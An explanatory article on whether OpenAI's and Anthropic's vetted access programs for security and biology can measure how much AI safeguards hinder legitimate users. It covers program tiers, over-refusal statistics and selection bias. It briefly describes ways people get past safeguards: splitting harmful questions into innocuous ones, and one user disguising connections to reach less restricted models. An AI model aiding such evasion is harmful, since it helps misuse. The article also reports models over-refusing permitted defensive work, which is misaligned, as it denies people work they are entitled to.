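# Can vetted access programs reveal what AI safeguards cost legitimate users?

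## Why might access programs show what safeguards cost?

In an access program, the developer of an AI model checks who a user is and then gives that user a less restricted version of the model than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, run such programs for security professionals and life scientists. The public version is called the standard tier, and the version for admitted users is called the relaxed tier. The tiers differ in their safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Safeguards also get in the way of people whose work is harmless or even protective, and how much useful work is lost as a result is an open question. Comparing users of the two tiers looks like a way to answer it, since both tiers are in use at the same time.

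*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares one model's responses to the same request in two access tiers. The user asks for a working demonstration of an already public software flaw, which a defender needs to confirm that a repair has closed it. In the standard tier, either the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and points the user to Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), OpenAI's program for security workers, or the model declines and offers safer substitutes, such as a tool that checks for affected software versions. In the relaxed tier, the model writes and documents the demonstration and offers to add a repaired version for comparison. OpenAI presents the task as defensive work in an authorized environment, but the request does not say who is asking or why, and an attacker could send the same one.

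GPT‑5.5 under TAC, the relaxed tier, also declines a further request to run a test against a live system. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive variant for a smaller set of partners, carries it out. OpenAI chose both examples, so they show that the tiers behave differently, but not how often working defenders are blocked or how much time they lose as a result.

### How safeguards work

A trained refusal is part of the model itself, because the model learns during training to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February announcement that launched TAC, gives credential theft as an example of what the company's models learn to refuse.

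A classifier is a smaller AI system outside the model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

When a safeguard blocks a request, the system sometimes falls back to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that tripped the classifiers for cybersecurity or for biology and chemistry went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. With a fallback, the user loses the difference between a very good answer and a fairly good one, rather than the whole answer, as with a refusal. Customers who build their own software on Fable 5 get no fallback unless they configure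 one, so they can lose more to the same classifier than someone using the chat window.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, which researchers call unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many methods hide the knowledge without deleting it. Unlearning also fits badly with access programs. A developer can switch a classifier off for one account and leave it on for others, but giving verified users the deleted knowledge would require maintaining a second model that still had it.

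Several relaxed tiers consist of the standard model with some restrictions removed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI did something similar for biology at the end of October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT‑Rosalind‑6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as OpenAI's main model, GPT‑6 Astra, with no added training data or further tuning. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, GPT‑Rosalind‑6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. Because the weights are identical, greater knowledge in one model cannot explain the gap. The gap does not measure lost work, however, because these were test questions about dangerous biology and nobody's research depended on the answers.

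### Why legitimate users get blocked

Some blocks are mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on Fable 5 in its first days, though it soon got a normal answer. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and developers can hope to reduce such false positives by building better classifiers.

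Dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective and harmful purposes, are a harder case. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity inherently dual-use because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a weakness also lets an intruder exploit it. The company says this is why its generally available models block most cyber work. When a safeguard blocks a request from a penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its own systems), it is working as Anthropic intended, but the tester still doesn't get help.

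Reading the request more carefully would not settle such cases, because whether a model should answer depends on who is asking and why, and the text does not reliably show either. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. A system that judges only the text will therefore refuse some legitimate users (over-refusal) and help some malicious ones (under-refusal). Loosening it to help the first group also helps the second, especially because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into a series of ordinary-looking ones.

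The burden of safeguards falls very unevenly. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes the many people who never ask about viruses or software flaws. On its help page, Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research and warns people with cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates. Wybitul similarly estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most of the burden, if there is much, falls on a few professions, and access programs admit people from those professions.

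Defenders may not be able to avoid refusals by telling a model that their work is authorized. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak configurations), the highest rate for any task, and none of the requests to analyze logs. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student claimed authorization, for instance by mentioning the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

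These figures need some discounting because the models date from 2024 and refusals were counted by an automatic search for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, the search found refusals in 50% and human readers in 35%, so the 12.2% is best read as an upper bound. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorization from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because retrying only refused prompts could lower the rate but not raise it. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that stating one's role in the chat helped.

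Wybitul would not expect such a statement to help, since anyone can make one. His 2025 proposal relies on evidence from outside the conversation. A developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and attaches a check to each, perhaps an identity document for moderately risky laboratory methods and a biosafety certificate for the question about viral proteins. The model answers only users who have the required credential. Where the model would have refused anyway, he argues, nobody is worse off, because a legitimate user can now choose between the refusal and the check. The same year, cybersecurity policy researchers made a similar case for what they called "differential access". They wanted developers to favor defenders when giving out powerful tools, with fewer and better-vetted recipients as the tools grew more dangerous. They also warned that denying everyone access would leave defenders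 exposed to attackers who had found similar tools elsewhere. One of their schemes used a filter that blocks risky requests from most users but allows them from authenticated security researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic later built something close to this.

User complaints also encouraged this shift. When OpenAI added a more permissive model to TAC in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that earlier models had refused dual-use questions from some of the company's security partners. Such complaints show that safeguards hinder legitimate users, but measuring how much requires comparing their work under stricter and looser safeguards.

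### What a comparison would need

If a security engineer joins an access program and fixes more flaws in the following month than in the month before, the relaxed tier may have helped her, but she may also have had a quieter month, a new colleague or a better model. TAC launched in February 2026 around GPT‑5.3‑Codex and by May was offering GPT‑5.5, so a member's output could have risen between those dates even if the safeguards had not changed. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to compare members with similar people who stayed in the standard tier over the same months.

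Statisticians have a notation for what the comparison group has to supply. Pick an outcome, say the number of flaws the engineer fixes and confirms in a month. Write Y(1) for the number she would reach with relaxed access and Y(0) for the number she would reach in that same month with standard access. The cost of safeguards, for her and for this outcome, is

Y(1) − Y(0).

As a hypothetical example, if a user would fix 14 flaws a month in the relaxed tier and 11 in the standard tier, the safeguards reduce her output by three fixes a month. For a programmer who writes billing software and never triggers a classifier, both values might be 20, so the safeguards would make no difference. The average effect therefore depends on which users are included.

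Researchers can observe only one of the two values. The engineer spends the month in one tier, so they can only guess what she would have done in the other. She can't repeat the month under the other condition because she now knows the flaws she has already fixed. A model is easier to study in this respect because a tester can send it the same request twice, once with the safeguards and once without, as OpenAI did for its illustration. But the burden of safeguards falls on people's work, which can't be rerun this way.

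Researchers can estimate the missing value from other people. The cleanest way is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets relaxed access, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. Often nobody will run such a trial, so researchers look for a natural experiment, in which something outside their control and unrelated to the outcome decided who got access. For example, if a developer had a thousand equally qualified applicants for five hundred places and chose among them by lottery, the rejected applicants' results would be a fairly good estimate of how the admitted applicants would have done without admission.

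Access programs seem to offer a ready-made comparison between members, who have relaxed access, and ordinary users, who have standard access. Both groups work in the same months, in some cases with the same underlying model, and the developer can see how each group uses it. The hope is that subtracting ordinary users' average output from members' average output will show how much safeguards reduce output. Wybitul similarly suggested that developers use partial rollouts to measure how access controls affect a model's usefulness. When OpenAI launched TAC, it said it expected to adjust its safeguards based on what it learned from early participants.

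The subtraction works only if ordinary users show what members would have achieved in the standard tier, which is doubtful because access wasn't assigned at random. Members applied, presumably because safeguards were hindering them, and the developer then chose among the applicants by its own criteria. A professional security team would probably fix more flaws than the average user under any safeguards. This selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if both had the same access, could easily be larger than the difference the safeguards cause.

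Another worry is that the groups are small. Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to what it described as a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and planned to begin its biology program with a small number of researchers. In a group that small, a few unusually productive members can shift the average considerably.

Much of what members achieve also stays secret, at least for a time, because security teams do not disclose weaknesses they have not yet fixed and drug companies do not reveal their unpublished drug candidates. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that GPT‑5.5‑Cyber had already helped validate serious vulnerabilities during early testing, but left the details for a later publication.

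## Which programs exist, and who gets in?

OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-documented access programs, most of which serve people who work in cybersecurity. Both companies rewrote their rules several times during 2026. People who joined what looked like the same program in May and in November may have received different models, with different requests still blocked. Anyone comparing members with ordinary users therefore needs to know which rules applied in which month.

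### OpenAI's programs for security work

OpenAI launched TAC as a pilot on February 5, 2026 because, it said, restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered people acting in good faith. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only program. All members still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the company continued to prohibit stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorization.

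In April the program grew and split into levels. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that OpenAI was opening the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. Those figures describe the planned expansion, not actual membership. Members at the highest level got GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 tuned to refuse fewer security tasks, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Axios reported that only about 40 organizations were getting Claude Mythos Preview at the time, because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely.

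By May 7, members had GPT‑5.5 with classifiers that blocked less. OpenAI said they could now use it for finding and ranking vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, reverse engineering, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking that patches work. The safeguards still blocked credential theft, evading detection, maintaining access to a compromised system, deploying malware, and exploiting other people's systems. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which went to defenders of critical infrastructure, allowed more. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT‑5.5 on every security test. Because the two models differ mostly in what they refuse, comparing them is a fairly convenient way to measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users.

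On June 22, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported the start of a partner program under a new name, Daybreak. The program let approved security vendors use GPT‑5.5 with TAC in their customer products and services. Those customers could benefit from the relaxed tier without applying for it, so a researcher who counted them as ordinary users would probably underestimate the difference between the tiers.

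Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. On August 10 OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue gave members GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the outer guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. The model kept the refusals it had learned in training. Red added GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at specialized tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and linking several into one attack.

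Comparing Blue with the standard tier would show roughly how much the classifiers hinder legitimate users. The difference between Red and the standard tier would also include the benefit of extra training. Blue changed very little for the riskiest work. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% in the standard tier and 2.0% under Blue.

The share of OpenAI's models that Blue covers has shrunk since August. According to OpenAI's help page as of November 30, 2026, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol. They get the standard safeguards on GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol and GPT‑6.1 Terra, unless their organization also has Red approval. Blue makes no difference on the newest models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, where only Red loosens the safeguards.

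Approval doesn't automatically turn on the relaxed tier either. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then also has to switch on a setting that is off by default. A researcher would therefore need the logs of individual requests to find out who used the relaxed tier, because membership records only show who had access to it.

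OpenAI released its strongest security model, GPT‑6 Cyber, on November 5. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorized vulnerability research and rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The first users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, but at the end of November organizations still needed separate approval to use the model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, OpenAI said GPT‑6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse. So if GPT‑6 Cyber's users fix more flaws than Astra's users, part of the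 difference will come from the better model.

OpenAI may ask about an organization's security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. The company weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion favors people who would probably have been productive in the standard tier too, so the admission rule introduces selection bias. A large contract does not guarantee admission.

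Individuals have fewer options than they did in August, when OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organizations. By November 30 individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception. Individuals must be at least 18, and since September 1 OpenAI has required them to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login. The Vanguard USA reported in November that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, counting Blue and Red together.

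### Anthropic's programs for security work

Anthropic began by selecting a small number of large organizations for Project Glasswing, which launched on April 7, 2026 and gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and the company withheld it from general release. aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster* counted twelve partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and about forty other groups responsible for critical software.

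On June 2 Anthropic added 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that they included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, and that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. The total rose to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026), and each organization had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It planned to prioritize essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. Anthropic chose members for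 the importance of the systems they protect, so the average Claude customer does not represent them well.

Anthropic also ran the original CVP, which gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. On October 6 it merged the two programs into a new CVP with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Every tier includes the Mythos models. IntuitionLabs describes the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Comparing the two avoids a problem with GPT‑6 Cyber, where the relaxed tier also brings a more skilled model.

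Defense Access covers the everyday work of protecting systems: investigating incidents, taking malware apart, writing detection rules, and confirming suspected vulnerabilities. Security teams at companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies can apply, as can operators of critical infrastructure of any size. Anthropic's announcement, published in Spanish by Nex Panamá as *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, gives regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples of such operators. The tier also admits individuals, such as open-source maintainers and independent researchers with a record of reporting flaws.

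The checks for this tier are fairly light. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its terms of December 2, 2026, requires an individual to show a government photo ID and says they may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also provide its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that its staff log in with more than a password. Anthropic aims to decide within two days and sets no default limit on how many people in an organization can use the tier. From December 15, it also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to connect to the model. Users on Claude's free plan cannot join, but customers who reach Claude through a linked cloud account can apply without a paid Claude plan.

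Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Only organizations can apply, and each can give access to at most 75 people. An in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses) has to document the employer's security program and show certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of independent evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from client work. Every applicant must confirm that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls.

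Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks, but on December 2 they were taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported in October that Red Team members are still blocked in real time from actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

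Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack the most sensitive systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. It allows up to 25 people per organization. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and sets no target time. Members of Glasswing moved into this tier automatically for the models they already used. New applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and describe the work that they can't do with Red Team Access, so this route selects people whom that tier's safeguards hinder. They probably have more to gain from relaxed access than most security professionals, so their gains would be a poor measure of how much safeguards hinder the profession as a whole.

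In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The company also warns that its safeguards may still mistakenly block members' permitted work. Defense Access relaxes the safeguards only partially. Help Net Security describes a test of multistage attacks in which Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts at some point and Red Team Access blocked none.

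Anthropic approves whole organizations, but some organizations can limit access to certain employees. An administrator assigns the tier to a workspace (a separate area with its own users and keys) in Anthropic's developer console, or to a role on Enterprise plans. On Team plans, everyone gets it. Anthropic advises against granting access to staff who do no security work. Many companies should therefore have some people in the relaxed tier and others in the standard tier, working on the same software in the same month. These colleagues make a better comparison than the general public does, although their managers will have chosen who gets access based on their jobs.

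In the developer console, if an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 seats, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts toward the limit.

Some customers can use Mythos indirectly without joining the CVP. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on August 21, argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly, and that an attacker can do much less with only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic therefore let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products. Under the CVP terms, a member firm needs additional approval for each service in which it uses Claude for clients, and it may not yet offer a product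 in which customers prompt the model themselves.

According to International Business Times Australia, Google competes with the other two for security customers. Google was also one of the first Glasswing partners, so its security staff had relaxed-tier access to a rival's model.

### What else comes with membership

A comparison has to account for what else members receive. When Glasswing began, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to aicentral. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations and helped scan and patch widely used projects. In August it announced a further $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits when it launched TAC. In November it backed a $1 billion program that includes subsidized access for government agencies and essential services with limited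 resources.

Free credits could increase a team's output even if the safeguards stayed the same, because the team could afford to scan more code. Suppose a utility joins a program and receives relaxed access and a large credit grant in the same week, and the number of flaws it fixes rises from 20 a month to 35. No one could tell from its records alone how much of the increase came from each. But not all members receive credits. OpenAI's first $10 million in credits went through a separate grant program for teams with a record of finding and repairing flaws, so a researcher who knew which members had grants could compare them with members who had none.

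Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, unless their organization has an exemption. Starting with its next safeguards release, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible companies will be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which the developer does not store a customer's requests. Customers have to arrange that separately. Organizations that can't let an outside company store details of their weaknesses may decide not to join, and those organizations are unlikely to be a random sample of defenders.

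The security requirements also add to the selection bias, because members will tend to be better organized than non-members. A large bank probably already has controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may find even replacing access keys every week a nuisance.

### Programs for the life sciences

The life-science programs matter for the same comparison, but they admit users differently. In early September 2026, IntuitionLabs described Anthropic's LSVP as invite-only, with reduced biology safeguards for vetted researchers. Everyone else used Fable 5.1, which can route biology questions to the less capable Claude Opus 5. CVP membership does not help biologists because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

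OpenAI has used several names for its biology access, including the Life Science Research Special Access Program and Trusted Access for Biology Research. It also has a biodefense offer and the GPT‑Rosalind models. GPT‑Rosalind‑6, released in October, shares its weights with Astra, so the two are OpenAI's closest counterpart to Fable and Mythos.

Both differ from programs that make AI cheaper for scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), published on August 27, offered 10,000 subscription seats for a year. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. This offer affects what scientists pay and how much they can use Claude, while the LSVP affects what Claude will answer. A biologist could plausibly have both, and would then use Claude more for two different reasons.

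Security programs admit individuals to their lower tiers, while biology programs deal mainly with institutions. One likely reason is that independent security researchers can offer more evidence of legitimate use that a developer can check. They can point to public credits for flaws they have reported, or to an open-source project they maintain. Often they can also show that they own the system they want to test or have permission to attack it. Biologists' degrees and papers show that they are competent, but are little evidence of what they will do with an answer. Their institutions provide most of the limits on what they can do, such as biosafety reviews, supervision and secure laboratories. Wybitul proposed requiring similar evidence, a biosafety certificate, before a model would answer the most sensitive questions.

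Biological harm can also be harder to undo, because a software company can often repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Security programs also become stricter as the stakes rise, with Daybreak Red and the two upper tiers of the CVP open only to organizations.

An institution's name is still weak evidence of harmless intent. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a May 2026 request for help with a grant application from a user affiliated with a military research institute. The project would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models by disguising the connection.

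Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers in its report meant harm. It closed their accounts because they combined sensitive research with attempts to hide what they were doing, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Some requests had come through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. In that situation, the developer can know which organization holds the account without knowing who is making the request. This gives developers a reason to start with a few researchers they know well, although any comparison would then include very few people.

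The table sets out the main terms, with the date to which each applies.

| Program and date | Who can get in | What it unlocks | Seats or published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, Nov. 30, 2026 | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work, with reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier models | "Thousands" across Blue and Red (November) |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red, Nov. 30, 2026 | Organizations, with a few individual exceptions | Authorized attack testing, newest models and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber needs separate approval | Included in the figure above |
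| Anthropic CVP, Defense Access, Dec. 2, 2026 | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default seat limit |
| Anthropic CVP, Red Team Access, Dec. 2, 2026 | Organizations | Penetration testing and exploit development | 75 people per organization |
| Anthropic CVP, Specialized Access, Dec. 2, 2026 | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Attack testing of critical systems | 25 people per organization; Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June |
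| Anthropic LSVP, early Sept. 2026 | Vetted researchers, by invitation | Biology work that the standard tier blocks | Small initial group |
| OpenAI GPT‑Rosalind‑6, late Oct. 2026 | Life-science users | More answers on risky biology than Astra gives | No figure |

### Should developers choose the defenders?

These rules let private companies decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. OpenAI does not promise admission even to paying customers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A small firm with two certified testers can apply for Red Team Access, but a freelance penetration tester with an excellent record cannot. A foreign power company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review in which the US government takes part.

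According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without applying for access, and strip out the guardrails. If these researchers are right, a strict admission policy hinders defenders more than it hinders the attackers it is meant to stop. The argument weakens the further open-weight models fall behind the restricted ones.

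Both companies reply that they want to admit as many defenders as they safely can. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but considers broad access for defenders crucial because attackers will use AI too. In May it said it expected to widen access as it got better at verifying users and monitoring misuse. Anthropic says its restrictions give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get similar models. It also points to the tools that deliver patches and alerts to people outside the program.

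The record partly supports these complaints. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access in April. In December, it had a program that accepted applications from individuals and aimed to answer them within two days. A maintainer of a small but important project had no obvious way to get Mythos in the spring and can now apply for it. This weakens the complaint that only large companies get the best tools, but developers still choose which defenders get access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but it also judges the new application.

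Access has also narrowed. Between August and the end of November, OpenAI closed the ordinary route for individuals to apply for Red and released new models on which Blue has no effect. An independent researcher who joined Daybreak Blue in August could still use GPT‑5.6 Sol with fewer refusals in November, but on GPT‑6.2 Astra she faced the same safeguards as the public.

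## What exactly would the comparison measure?

Members of an access program differ from ordinary users in more than the safeguards they face. They may also have a more capable model, free credits, help from the developer's staff, and more experience. The difference in output between the two groups is therefore a sum:

gap = safeguards + model capability + credits and support + who the users are.

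Suppose ordinary users fix 12 flaws a month. Program members would fix 18 with the same model, safeguards and budget, because they are better at the work. Credits raise that to 21, a more capable model to 25, and looser safeguards to 30. Members then fix 18 more flaws a month than ordinary users, and looser safeguards account for five of those.

The same sum can be written exactly. Let M(s, m, c) be members' average output with safeguards s, model m, and credits and support c. Let O(s, m, c) be the average for ordinary users. A 1 stands for what members get and a 0 for what ordinary users get. The gap, M(1,1,1) − O(0,0,0), then equals

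[M(1,1,1) − M(0,1,1)] + [M(0,1,1) − M(0,0,1)] + [M(0,0,1) − M(0,0,0)] + [M(0,0,0) − O(0,0,0)].

The brackets follow the order of the terms in the verbal sum. Researchers observe only M(1,1,1) and O(0,0,0), so they have to estimate the values in between or find a comparison in which some of the brackets are zero.

The size of each term depends on the order of the steps. If the developer loosened the safeguards on the weaker model, members might gain two fixes instead of five, because that model would fail at many of the newly permitted tasks. The better model would then add seven fixes instead of four. The total would be the same, but a researcher has to state which model the safeguards apply to.

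Safeguards also interact. On OpenAI's set of advanced security requests, removing the outer guardrails from GPT‑5.6 Sol made almost no difference because its trained refusals remained. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which received further training, completed 95.0% of the requests.

### What differs between the tiers

Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1 comes close to isolating the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, so they don't differ in underlying capability. For the next version, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes any difference in the pair's test scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Both configurations get the same tasks in a test, but a comparison between people using them would also reflect differences in credits and in the users themselves.

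Even this pair doesn't show the full burden on legitimate users. Mythos has trained refusals too, and any useful work they prevent is missing from both sides of the comparison. Each program also lifts only some of the classifiers. In June, Anthropic said members of its planned biology program would have the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but keep the cybersecurity ones.

The standard tier also changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that people could now use the public model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. A team that only searches for flaws would therefore gain less from joining the program in November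 than in June.

OpenAI's Daybreak switch could also remove differences between users from the comparison. In Codex, OpenAI lets an approved member turn reduced refusals on or off for each request, so the same person can work in both tiers on the same model. But members will probably turn reduced refusals on when they expect a refusal, and those tasks may be harder than the rest. The comparison would then mix the effect of the safeguards with differences between the tasks.

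OpenAI's Cyber models have had further training, which can change a model's skills as well as its refusals. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber comes fairly close to changing only refusals, since OpenAI trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive. GPT‑5.4‑Cyber is harder to classify. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), it refused less than GPT‑5.4 and also added capabilities, including reverse engineering. If GPT‑5.4 refuses a reverse engineering task and GPT‑5.4‑Cyber completes it, the result alone doesn't show whether OpenAI removed a refusal or added a skill. Researchers could compare the models on tasks that both accept, where a difference should come from capability, but the capability difference on refused tasks could be larger or smaller.

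The capability term can even be negative. In OpenAI's tests, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team that mostly writes such reports might do slightly worse after switching models, and a researcher who ignored the difference in capability would wrongly blame the looser safeguards.

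GPT‑Rosalind combined several changes when it launched in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model built for biology and drug discovery that outperformed GPT‑5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as searching the literature and designing laboratory protocols. OpenAI's life-science staff and consultancies including McKinsey were also available to help customers find uses for the model and integrate it into their systems. If a member's lab did better than a lab using GPT‑5.4, looser safeguards would be only one of several plausible reasons. The October version, GPT‑Rosalind‑6, has the same weights as GPT‑6 Astra, so a comparison between those two would involve no difference in underlying capability. A study that pooled GPT‑Rosalind users from the whole year would average two quite different comparisons.

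In April 2026, members of Project Glasswing had early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model scored far above its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and said it was not releasing the new model generally because of that jump in capability. Comparing Glasswing members with ordinary customers that month would mostly show what people lost by waiting for a better model. That loss extended well beyond dangerous work, since even an accountant who never triggers a classifier had to wait. The accountant's wait ended when Fable 5 was released in June, but a penetration tester still faced the classifiers.

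The table shows which terms remain in each comparison.

| Comparison | Model capability | Credits and support | Who the users are | What the gap mostly reflects, apart from the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Vanishes | Remains | Remains | The classifiers that Mythos lifts |
| GPT‑6 Sol with Daybreak on and off, same person | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes, but the tasks may differ | The safeguards that Daybreak loosens |
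| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and GPT‑5.5 | Probably small | Remains | Remains | Classifiers and trained refusals |
| GPT‑5.4‑Cyber and GPT‑5.4 | Remains | Remains | Remains | Fewer refusals and new skills |
| GPT‑Rosalind (April) and GPT‑5.4 | Remains | Remains, including staff and consultants | Remains | A specialized model with support |
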